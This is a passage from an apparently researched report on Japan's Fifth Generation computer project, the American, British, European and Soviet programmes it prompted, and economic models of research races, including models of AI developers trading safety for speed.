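The programs that ran on the machines are better evidence of what the project achieved. One of them, MGTP, was a theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. It ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one, which is impressive because processors in a parallel machine often sit idle waiting for each other. MGTP also settled some open questions in algebra.

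The committee reported that MGTP was 400 to 1,000 times faster than OTTER, a leading American prover running on a workstation. Most of that gap came from using more processors. On a single PIM processor, MGTP was two to five times faster than OTTER, partly because of a better search method.

Other programs gained less. A simulator for checking circuit designs ran 166 times faster on 256 processors, and a program for comparing proteins ran about 85 times faster. A legal reasoning system cut a search for similar court cases from over two hours on one processor to about three minutes on 64.

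ICOT's equation solver ran only about six times faster on 16 processors than on one. On one test problem, it took 443 minutes on a single processor, while a competing program took 90. With 12 processors, ICOT's solver finished in 79 minutes, so on this problem the parallel hardware mainly made up for a slower program.

### The extra year and the follow-on

The project was due to end in March 1992. Partway through the final stage, MITI reviewed the schedule and added a year to evaluate and improve the complete system. In June 1992 the Japanese government announced that it would give the software away to anyone, including foreigners.

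Most of the software on offer needed a PSI, a Multi-PSI or a PIM, and few people outside the project had one. ICOT had a version of KL1 for Unix, the operating system common on research workstations, but it was too slow and limited for large programs. An interim evaluation in June 1992 therefore recommended moving the software to ordinary computers.

A two-year follow-on began in April 1993, days after the final evaluation, dated 30 March. ICOT's engineers produced KLIC, a version of KL1 for Unix workstations, and Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) compared its performance with the PIM's. ICOT closed in March 1995, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*. This is why sources give 1992, 1993 or 1995 as the end of the project.

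On the whole, MITI completed the project rather than replacing it, since an official committee compared the results with the original goals before the follow-on started. However, MITI began preparing a new programme before that evaluation was finished. *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (황, 1992), a Korean assessment, reports that the founding committee for Real World Computing, a ten-year research programme, met on 19 and 20 May 1992. The final evaluation came ten months later.

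### Success or failure?

The evaluation committee concluded that the project had opened a new generation of computers and offered a model for Japan's national projects. It also admitted that many problems remained before anyone could build full-scale practical systems.

The New York Times had already reached the opposite verdict in June 1992. Its article, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close" without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, said that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had failed to meet such grand goals.

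Later press accounts have been harsher and sometimes less accurate. In 2024, Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* called the project a "disastrous failure" and said that the government withdrew all its funding in 1992, although MITI paid for the extra year and then began the follow-on project.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project achieved its purpose, which was basic research for the benefit of the international community. They say critics were wrong to judge it by whether it made Japanese industry more competitive, because that was never its aim.

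The 1981 plan does not support the first part of this argument. It promised a contribution to the world, but it also listed meeting international competition among its aims and forecast that fifth generation machines would become the core computers of the 1990s. Nakamura and Shibuya's account of what happened afterwards is better supported. They found that research begun under the project continued without government money, which they consider unusual.

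Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, are more cautious. They found that the project helped knowledge spread between organisations. Japanese researchers seldom changed employers at the time, so a temporary institute with staff on loan from many companies gave them a chance to work together that the labour market did not. But Odagiri and colleagues doubted whether the project could be a model for later ones.

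Foreign governments copied parts of the Fifth Generation project. Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist whom ICOT's evaluators consulted, thought its main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he describes planning as the project's most valuable part, because it brought Japan's experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future. If he is right, much of the benefit came before ICOT had built anything.

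### Why so few people used the machines

A common explanation is that ordinary computers improved too quickly. *Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992), an outside assessment from June 1992, explained that the maker of a specialised processor has to recover its development costs from a small number of buyers. A mass-market chip earns enough to pay for constant improvement, and it can eventually compete even at tasks that suit it badly. If a specialised processor starts out four times faster than an ordinary one and doubles in speed every three years, while ordinary processors become four times faster over the same period, its lead is gone in six years.

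ICOT seems to have had no lasting advantage of this kind, judging by Furukawa's figures. The speed of its individual processors on sequential programs quadrupled every three years, but so did the number of components that the industry could fit on a chip. Ordinary computers had still not overtaken the PIM by 1992. Stickel noted that its processors ran KL1 faster than standard ones and that no other available machine suited ICOT's work better. But buyers had good reason to expect that the advantage would not last, which was enough to make the PIM unattractive.

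Another possibility is that logic programming was the wrong choice. The best evidence is ICOT's own experience with speech and language. Its researchers found that they lacked knowledge about the world, which faster inference could not supply. They could not collect enough of it themselves, and hoped to rely on large dictionaries and encyclopedic databases that other projects were compiling. Today's AI models get much of this knowledge from training data rather than from handwritten rules. In 1993 the evaluation committee still listed learning and pattern recognition as subjects for future research.

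Logic programming still worked well for proving theorems, where the facts and rules are few and exact. Stickel's narrower complaint was that ICOT had written everything in KL1, including some heavily used parts that would have run faster in another language. That was a reasonable way to find out what KL1 could do, but a company would have had to rewrite its existing software to benefit.

The companies might also have ignored a good product because they had little at stake, since they lent engineers but did not pay for the research. A company that had paid half the cost might have insisted on machines that ran its customers' programs. The companies did get trained people back. Ishikawa counted around 100 young engineers in the project, and the New York Times credited it with training hundreds or perhaps thousands, a figure that must include people outside ICOT.

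The follow-on project's free software, KLIC, let anyone with a Unix workstation run KL1 without buying a PIM. KL1 still never became widely used, so expensive hardware cannot be the full explanation. Programmers may have found the language unsuited to their problems, or they may have had too much existing work in other languages by 1994. The evidence from KLIC cannot separate these two reasons.

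## How did rival states answer Japan, and what became of their programmes?

The United States mounted the largest response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to develop machine intelligence, on top of its usual computing budget. Britain launched the Alvey Programme in 1983, the European Community launched ESPRIT in 1984, and the Soviet Union launched START in 1985. Japan's plans helped start all four programmes but had much less effect on their pace or how they ended.

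### A technology base and three military machines

The Strategic Computing programme grew out of an argument between two DARPA officials. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) reconstructs the argument from interviews and agency papers. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought microchips, computer architecture (how a machine's processors and memory fit together) and AI software were ready for rapid progress. He wanted to fund all three and see what became possible. He compared demanding specific results to asking explorers to describe a country before they had seen it.

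Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, agreed that the research was worth doing, but he wanted it to produce military machines with delivery dates because he did not expect Congress to fund it otherwise.

The plan of October 1983 gave each man part of what he wanted. Kahn's three fields became a "technology base", which the planners drew as the lower layers of a pyramid. Above it they put one application for each armed service. The Autonomous Land Vehicle would be a driverless scout for the Army, the Pilot's Associate would advise Air Force pilots in the cockpit, and a battle management system would help naval commanders plan operations.

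Cooper expected the applications to advance the research, because they required abilities that no computer had. The planners estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when ordinary computers managed 30 to 40 million. The vehicle would also need an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. It would have to apply about 7,000 rules per second, while existing systems managed 50 to 100.

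The applications and the technology base started together, but engineers who begin designing a vehicle in the first year cannot build it around a computer that someone else may invent in the fifth. Contracting delays made this worse. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the vehicle contract in August 1984, but most of the research teams meant to supply its vision software did not have contracts until 1985 or 1986.

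### Did Japan cause the programme or help to sell it?

Kahn had long wanted more money for computing research. He took his idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its plan, but Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence. Cooper did not consider the Japanese project a major threat. Both men visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and had chosen the wrong technical path.

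Cooper nevertheless saw that he could use Japan to help get the money. He later told the historians that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress, and had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument.

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in a technology Americans had invented. Congress was more worried about Japan than DARPA was. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to Japan. Battista thought DARPA should spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year.

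Cooper's account needs some caution because he gave it in the 1990s, when it was easy to say that the Fifth Generation project had never been frightening. Japan is more prominent in documents from the time. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified the size of the budget by citing competition with Japan, which had already overtaken the United States in memory chips. He wrote the proposal for Cooper, before they had a finished plan to show Congress.

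Japan may also have influenced one of the technical targets. Kahn's draft of May 1983 called for logic machines that could make 100 million inferences per second by 1990, the lowest speed that Japan's planners would accept for their own final machine. But in the same draft, Kahn replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the main rival and kept the same three fields of research, so he had probably not chosen those fields in response to a particular rival.

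Other influential people were sincerely alarmed. Michael Dertouzos, who ran a large computing laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, phoned and wrote to company presidents about the Japanese plan. Partly as a result, American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. It opened in September 1983 with 19 members and spent $300 million over the next eight years. Many founding members were wary of taking government money.

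Kahn would probably have asked for a large computing programme even without Japan, and President Reagan's military build-up would have made some money available. Japan probably mainly led Congress to approve the programme more quickly and with fewer doubts. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, gives Japan more weight but also describes an administration already inclined to support military technology.

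### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The vehicle had the most precise timetable of the three applications. The planned speeds below and most of the results come from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). The 1987 road results come from Roland and Shiman.

| Year | Planned in 1983 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Up to 10 km/h on roads | 1 km of road at about 3 km/h |
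| 1986 | Avoiding fixed obstacles on roads, about 100 m apart | 4 km of road at 10 km/h |
| 1987 | Up to 5 km/h off-road | On roads, a top speed of 20 km/h and an average of 14 km/h, avoiding plastic bins at up to 8 km/h; off-road, 3.5 to 5 km/h |
| 1989 | Up to 10 km/h off-road | Nothing: DARPA had cancelled the vehicle |
| 1990 | 80 km/h on roads | Nothing: DARPA had cancelled the vehicle |

The vehicle was slow in 1985 and began avoiding obstacles about a year late, but by 1987 it had largely caught up. It was still far from the 1983 plan's goal of travelling 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h. Its longest off-road runs covered several kilometres, and it completed about 75 percent of them. It drove at up to half the speed of a person in a pickup truck, who covered the same course at 10 km/h.

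On roads, the vehicle steered mainly by a colour camera. Its software picked out the edges of the road in each image, calculated the centre line and plotted a path along it. The onboard computers then compared this path with the vehicle's position and corrected the steering.

DARPA added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one originally scheduled. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted it to coincide with congressional budget hearings. To be ready in time, Martin Marietta bought mostly standard components. The rules also allowed the vehicle to drive without using its camera for up to a quarter of the distance. The vehicle used its camera for 870 of the 1,016 metres and estimated its path from earlier images for the rest.

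Detecting the road was much harder than expected. The software was confused by shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, dirt that other vehicles had carried onto the road, and pebbles that glittered in the low autumn sun.

No single method worked everywhere. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote a fast program that treated the road as flat, so it failed on hills. Another program could handle hills but not curves. A third handled curves too, but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Martin Marietta always had a demonstration a few months away, so it had good reason to choose the program that suited its own test road. One supplier's obstacle-avoidance software worked on roads but was so specialised that the company could not test it in a car park.

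The NRC describes a similar problem with the off-road trials. The organisers chose routes that had no obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, so the recorded speeds do not show how it would have performed on unfamiliar ground.

The demonstrations also kept other researchers away. DARPA had intended the vehicle as a shared test bed where universities could try experimental software, but in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin Marietta's engineers ran more than 400 tests of their own. Their computers did not use the operating system standard in universities, and the site was not connected to the ARPANET, which linked most of the researchers.

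On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's most successful road demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told them that demonstrations had too much influence on the work. He said Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques instead of using the new research. DARPA then dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed. Running it would have cost $3–4 million a year, and few researchers wanted to use it.

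The Army did not want the vehicle either. It had no plans to use robot vehicles in combat, and one officer complained that this one was an easy target because it was huge, slow and white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

### The same goal without the demonstrations

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had foreseen some of these problems. He arranged for Carnegie Mellon to build its own vehicle, NavLab, which did not have to meet the public timetable. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres per second, so the researchers could try promising software that was still much too slow for Martin Marietta's vehicle. DARPA approved $1.2 million for the first two vehicles, but because of budget cuts the university built only one at the time. The first 42 months of Martin Marietta's project cost over $13 million.

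Carnegie Mellon later developed ALVINN, a neural network, which is a model trained on examples. It learned to steer from a human's driving, so nobody had to program in what the edge of a road looks like. According to the NRC, ALVINN was driving at over 80 km/h by 1991. This met the original road speed target one year late, with a method that Strategic Computing's managers had largely discounted.

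The demonstrations may still have been useful. ALVINN only had to follow a road, and its researchers had better computers and could learn from the earlier vehicle. The NRC also credits the first demonstration with a thousandfold improvement on earlier outdoor robots. But the timetable rewarded teams that could make an existing method go slightly faster by the next demonstration, so a team still learning how to train a neural network could not have competed.

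A vehicle from a German university outside the programme had meanwhile reached about 100 km/h on the autobahn. Its software relied on the motorway's regular layout and did not check for obstacles. An absolute target such as 80 km/h therefore means little unless the sponsor also fixes the driving conditions.

### The Pilot's Associate and naval battle management

The Pilot's Associate combined five expert systems, which assessed the situation, monitored the aircraft, planned the mission, suggested tactics and communicated with the pilot. The Good Science Project, which studies how governments fund research, reports that DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million to build versions of it. Both companies agreed to pay half the costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next American fighter.

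In March 1988, Lockheed's version flew a simulated mission. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack, but it took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. DARPA had expected this and planned to move the software to faster parallel computers in about 1990. A second demonstration went well in November 1989, but by about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a working cockpit.

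Slow computers were only part of the reason. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) reports that when Lockheed first connected its five expert systems, each followed its own strategy and together they gave the pilot conflicting advice. The engineers largely solved this by giving all five a shared map of the pilot's goals and plans. But they had no general method for recognising another aircraft's manoeuvre and predicting where it would lead, and faster computers could not have provided one.

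The Navy's system was much more successful. In 1985 DARPA's contractors began installing computers near Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The computers received the same data as the headquarters, and naval officers tested each new version of the system. The first expert system, which tracked the condition of ships and helped to assign them, arrived in June 1986. According to the Good Science Project, by 1987 the computers could do in 90 minutes some planning work that had taken 15 hours.

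The Navy demonstration took place where people would use the system, with the data they would use, so any changes the developers made to do well in it also made the software better at the Navy's real work. The Navy had agreed to pay part of the cost and could say what it needed, whereas nobody in the Army had asked for a robot scout. The Navy's problem was also easier, because the computers received information about ships as data and did not have to interpret pictures of a road.

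### Budget cuts and the turn away from AI

The planners had expected the budget to reach $150 million a year by 1986 and stay there. Roland and Shiman's figures show that it did not reach that level in the next few years.

| Fiscal year | Original plan ($ million) | Available ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

Over these four years, DARPA received about three quarters of the planned funding. The 1985 shortfall arose largely because Reagan's missile defence programme took over some of the work on chips. In 1986, Strategic Computing's allocation was $116 million, but Congress reserved $12 million of it for a new computing centre at Syracuse University.

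Most of the later shortfall came from efforts to reduce the federal deficit. A December 1985 law imposed automatic spending cuts, and Reagan exempted missile defence, so other military research had to absorb more of the cuts. DARPA's leaders also moved money from computing to other projects, including one to improve American armoured forces against Soviet ones. Strategic Computing had won its budget through fear of Japan, but then had to compete for money with programmes directed at the Soviet Union.

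At first, the cuts fell mainly on hardware. During 1986 the budget for computer architecture dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million.

DARPA's managers were already becoming less ambitious about AI. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who took over the computing office in 1985, doubted that the programme could produce AI systems for general use. A vision program that could follow a road would not be much help in a factory, for example. He therefore encouraged researchers to build systems for particular tasks.

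Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, replaced Amarel in November 1987 and was far more sceptical of AI. He thought expert systems were clever programming that did not bring researchers much closer to machine intelligence. He thought DARPA should wait, like a surfer, for a promising wave, and he did not believe AI would be the next one. In the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck describes Schwartz's cuts to AI as deep and brutal.

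Lack of money cannot fully explain those cuts, because the programme's 1988 budget was its largest. Schwartz also had some evidence for his view. The vehicle needed a different program for each kind of road, and two companies that DARPA had paid to develop general-purpose expert systems had not produced anything the applications could use. The programme's first phase was due to end in 1988, so he made his decision around when a formal gate would have been sensible. But DARPA had not said in advance what results AI researchers needed to show to keep their funding.

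Parallel computers had a clearer record, because they were getting faster and anyone could measure their speed. Schwartz's staff drafted a plan for a second phase, which DARPA never released. The plan removed machine intelligence's separate place in the pyramid and made it part of software. According to Salisbury, the agency stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in its annual reports and testimony to Congress after 1988, and the original AI goals had disappeared by 1990.

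The work on parallel computers continued in a larger federal programme for high-performance computing, whose researchers were building supercomputers and networks, mostly for scientific calculation. *Computer technology*, John Alic's review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this "a far stretch from advancing machine intelligence". DARPA had replaced the earlier programme without an official test of its results against the 1983 plan.

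DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history in 1992 but withdrew its support before they had finished. Roland explains that Howard Frank, the new head of the computing office, thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use a critical one against the agency.

### What survived

Speech recognition did best among the AI projects. By 1987, Carnegie Mellon had a system that could recognise 1,000 words as quickly as a person spoke them, with over 90 percent accuracy. Roland and Shiman say this research met its numerical goals, partly because faster computers became available. Researchers also improved programs that answered questions in ordinary English, and DARPA used one of them in the Navy's system.

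The programme's best-known parallel computer was the Connection Machine, built by Thinking Machines. Alic notes that 90 percent of these computers went to federal agencies or military contractors, and the company later went bankrupt. Like Japan's inference machines, they had few ordinary buyers. But their designers had learned to make thousands of processors work together, and that knowledge helped the builders of later supercomputers.

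Research on self-driving vehicles continued at Carnegie Mellon and in later military programmes. In 2004 DARPA tried another approach and offered a $1 million prize to any team whose vehicle could complete a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got further than nine miles. The agency doubled the prize and repeated the contest in 2005, when Stanford University won on a 132-mile course. Several people involved later started Google's self-driving car project.

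Commentators disagree about whether these results justify the money. Alic thinks calling Strategic Computing a failure would be misleading, because it had so many different aims and military technology can take 15 or 20 years to reach users. Salisbury considers the successes small for a programme that cost $1 billion. The delay Alic describes is a good reason to wait before judging the technology, but the 1983 plan also set dates and performance targets. Two of the three applications failed to meet them, and nobody produced the general machine intelligence at the top of the pyramid.

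### Britain's Alvey Programme

Britain's programme was the most direct response to Japan. British officials and researchers attended the Tokyo conference of October 1981, and in 1982 the government asked John Alvey, a senior engineer at British Telecom, to lead a committee on how Britain should respond. In 1983 ministers approved a five-year programme with a budget of £350 million, £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. Companies had to pay half the cost of their own research, while the government paid for the universities' share.

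The programme covered chips, software engineering, expert systems and how people communicate with computers. Its organisers wanted companies and universities to work together, hoping this would make Britain's computer industry more competitive. They also funded a few large demonstrations. One was a word processor that took dictation, also a goal of Japan's original plan.

Alvey had a much more thorough official evaluation than Strategic Computing. The government hired researchers from the universities of Sussex and Manchester to study the programme while it ran, and Ken Guy, Luke Georghiou and colleagues published their final report in 1991. They found that the programme had encouraged collaboration and produced good technical work, but had not made the industry competitive. By then Fujitsu, which had taken part in the Fifth Generation project, had bought control of ICL, Britain's largest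 computer maker and a leading participant in Alvey.

Japan had little to do with how Britain's programme ended. In 1986 another official committee, under Sir Austin Bide, proposed a successor costing about £1 billion. Ministers chose a much smaller one because they had come to believe that companies should pay for research that was close to producing a saleable product. They also expected British companies to make more use of European programmes. Japan's project was still running and its spending had risen, so competition with Japan gave ministers little reason to reduce Britain's spending.

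### The European Community's ESPRIT

ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research in Information Technology, was a less direct response to the Fifth Generation project. Before the Tokyo conference, Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had already begun meeting the heads of Europe's largest electronics companies, which were losing sales to American and Japanese competitors. Japan's announcement strengthened his case, but he would probably have proposed a programme without it.

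After a pilot phase in 1983, the European Community's governments approved a ten-year programme in February 1984. The first phase was to last five years and cost 1.5 billion ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro. The Community and the participants each paid half. AI was only one part of the research, which also covered chips, software, office systems and factory automation. Companies from different member states had to work together on each project, but the programme as a whole did not have to produce one particular machine.

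ESPRIT is the one programme of the four that clearly sped up, and the immediate reason was demand from European companies. They applied for so much of the money that the Commission committed the first phase's budget early. The second phase began about a year ahead of schedule, with about twice the budget.

Official reviewers of ESPRIT were pleased with the cooperation between companies and recommended that the programme continue. Any effect on sales was harder to show. Europe's computer makers were in serious difficulty by 1990, when Siemens took over Nixdorf, one of Germany's largest. ESPRIT nevertheless continued until 1998, when the European Union merged its work into a broader programme for information technology. By then, companies and research institutes in many countries had come to rely on the funding and would have defended it whatever happened in Japan.

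### The Soviet START project

The Soviet response was much smaller. In 1985 the authorities created START, a temporary team with a three-year term that drew on research groups in Novosibirsk, Moscow and Tallinn, an arrangement similar to that of Japan's institute. Vadim Kotov, a computer scientist in Novosibirsk, led the work. START's cost is difficult to compare with that of the other programmes because Soviet laboratories could not simply buy equipment and depended on state planners to supply it.

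START was prompted by Japan's project and partly modelled on it. Its team wanted to develop parallel computers and the software to use them. They built a workstation called Kronos, with a processor of their own design, and worked on a family of parallel machines called MARS. Western governments restricted exports of advanced computers to the Soviet Union, which gave the researchers another reason to design their own. Rivalry with the West also limited the components they could use.

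START ended in 1988, after its three years. It does not seem to have had an independent evaluation like Alvey's. The researchers had working prototypes, but Soviet industry never mass-produced Kronos. Some of the team stayed together in a new institute in Novosibirsk, but the collapse of the Soviet economy soon left them little money to continue.

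## What does a rival do to a programme's speed and caution?

Japan's plans prompted other states to start programmes, but Japan's later progress had little effect on how fast those states worked. Economists' models of research races predict a much stronger effect, because each competitor in them decides whether to speed up, ease off or give up based on how far ahead or behind it is.

The early models describe companies racing for a patent, where the first to finish takes most or all of the reward. These models can also apply to states when coming first is worth far more than coming second, as it might be with a new weapon. They fit economic rivalry less well, because a country whose chip industry comes second can still sell a lot of chips.

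### When the follower gives up

In some conditions, a tiny lead is enough to make a rival drop out of a race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed this in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, using a model of two firms that pay the same monthly cost for research. One firm starts slightly earlier, and each firm's chance of making the discovery in any month depends on how long it has been working. A firm working alone could expect a profit, but if both firms kept going, they would expect a loss.

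As both firms gain experience, the first firm always gets sooner to the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. After that it will never quit, so the second firm, which still expects a loss, would have to leave. The second firm can foresee this at the start, so it never enters, even though its chance of winning would have been almost as good.

The argument fails if the follower can overtake the leader, for example through a lucky breakthrough. Suppose the research has two stages, and nobody can begin the second without a preliminary discovery. A less experienced firm may make that discovery first and become the favourite, and the former leader may then be the one to quit.

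A follower can also overtake a leader that is slow to see the follower's progress. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and one step of progress in a month costs 8 while two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step, the follower needs two, and neither sees the other's work until the month is over. The follower could tie by taking two steps if the leader took only the one it needs. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have paid for speed it didn't need.

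Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone, the leader hurries 60 percent of the time. The follower takes the two steps 24 percent of the time and otherwise quits.

In this model, a follower that is two or more steps behind quits at once, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. Two firms that are level both hurry, unless the finish is a long way off. When the delay in seeing a rival's work is halved, the follower stays in only if it is at most half a step behind. With no delay, it quits as soon as it falls behind.

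### Why level competitors spend the most

A firm in that model can choose only between a few speeds. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985; published in the *Economic Journal* in 1987), two firms in a two-stage race can choose any level of effort and change it whenever either makes a breakthrough.

In an invented example, the prize is worth 10. Each firm chooses a breakthrough rate *p*, the average number of breakthroughs per decade at that pace, and pays 1 + *p*² per decade, where the 1 is the cost of keeping a laboratory open. The firms discount future money at a rate of 1 per decade. Solving Grossman and Shapiro's equations for these values gives the following rates.

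| State of the race | Breakthrough rate | Spending per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has finished the first stage | 1.8 each | 4.2 each |
| One firm has finished it | Leader 2.8, follower 1.3 | Leader 8.7, follower 2.6 |
| Both firms have finished it | 3.7 each | 14.4 each |

The firm that gets ahead speeds up because it is now one breakthrough away from the prize. The follower slows down because catching up would only get it into an expensive contest. If it does catch up, both firms work much harder, because the former leader has more to gain from finishing than when it was comfortably ahead, and each firm responds to the other's extra effort by increasing its own.

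If keeping a laboratory open cost 4 instead of 1, the follower would quit once it fell behind. Grossman and Shapiro found that quitting was also more likely when the prize was small or the firms discounted the future heavily.

They proved that the leader works harder than the follower and that both speed up when the follower catches up. A firm's response to first falling behind is less certain. It slowed down or quit in all their simulations, but they also constructed a simple case in which both firms speed up.

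Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reached similar conclusions by modelling a race in which only the gap between the competitors matters. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more as the gap closes. Uncertainty is important to this result. In their earlier model, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, because it is sure of staying ahead.

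In this framework, Grossman and Shapiro considered firms that carry out the first stage of research together and then compete. These firms avoid duplicate work, but they start the last stage level with each other, and firms spend the most when they are level in that stage. In some simulations, the two firms would have earned more in total by doing the first stage separately.

### Trading safety for speed

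*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Unlike the firms above, these teams can cause harm by hurrying. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

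A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. With an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would choose a level just under 0.2 and win, since a nearly 20 percent chance of success is better than none. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.3, where the follower could not outscore it even by giving up safety altogether. The leader then wins, with a 0.7 chance of disaster.

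The same reasoning works for any lead *Δ*. To win, the follower needs a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, and if it lets the leader win it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Trying to win is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can afford

*s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.8 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 0.2. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6. Halving the enmity from 1 therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead would.

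The follower in Armstrong and colleagues' model is harmless because it never builds anything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also considers races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Each state is then only partly responsible for overall safety, and both take less care. The paper reports that in an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap between rivals increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. According to the summary of that model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

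### Does it help to know how the rival is doing?

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own. They may know only their own, or they may know everyone's. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, and a high maximum means that ability counts for more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

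| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, strong teams also take large risks if their capabilities are close, which explains the top row. In the bottom row both teams are weak, and openness helps because some of them discover that they are too far apart for competing to be worthwhile.

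Armstrong and colleagues describe their main finding as a danger from too much information, and their formulas support this in the case of complete ignorance. Whether to reveal capabilities to a rival depends on the circumstances. When capabilities are public, more competitors raise the chance of disaster. With the values in the top row, it rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

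In the earlier model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, using a quantity they call decisiveness, which is lower when luck matters more. A state that is 0.3 ahead after subtracting its safety wins 86 percent of the time when decisiveness is 6, but only 57 percent when it is 1. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states are more careful.

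Luck also changes the effect of openness. In the plotted case, public capabilities were more dangerous than private ones only when decisiveness was above 6. Decisiveness is likely to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when states are improving an existing technology. Announcing results may therefore be fairly safe early in a field and become more dangerous once everyone knows which approach works.

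Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. Before October 1957 the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave little priority to speed. The launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the first American satellite followed within four months. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also exaggerated Soviet production of long-range missiles, hoping that the Americans would give up, but they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

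These cases are better evidence about speed than about caution, since neither includes a measurement of how much safety anyone gave up. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain one by a narrow gap that everyone could see and the other by a wide gap that existed only in American estimates. But a simpler explanation would fit both cases equally well, which is that the United States spent more because it learned or believed that it was behind.

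Two models from 2026 support openness more strongly. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms whose research can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm can stop for good at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they never go beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out slowly, a firm that stops may be left behind for a long time while the danger continues, so both may go on until disaster strikes.

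Even immediate news does not make the firms as cautious as a single firm would be. In one of the paper's examples, with moderate values for the danger and the intensity of competition, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of development, while two competing firms could go as far as 3.5. Faster news can also backfire when the firms only partly trust each other. Each firm loses less by waiting, so each may prefer the other to stop first.

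*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Danger arises when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. If safety research advances at 40 percent of the firms' top speed, a firm that starts level with it and runs at top speed for a year must then pause for a year and a half to let it catch up.

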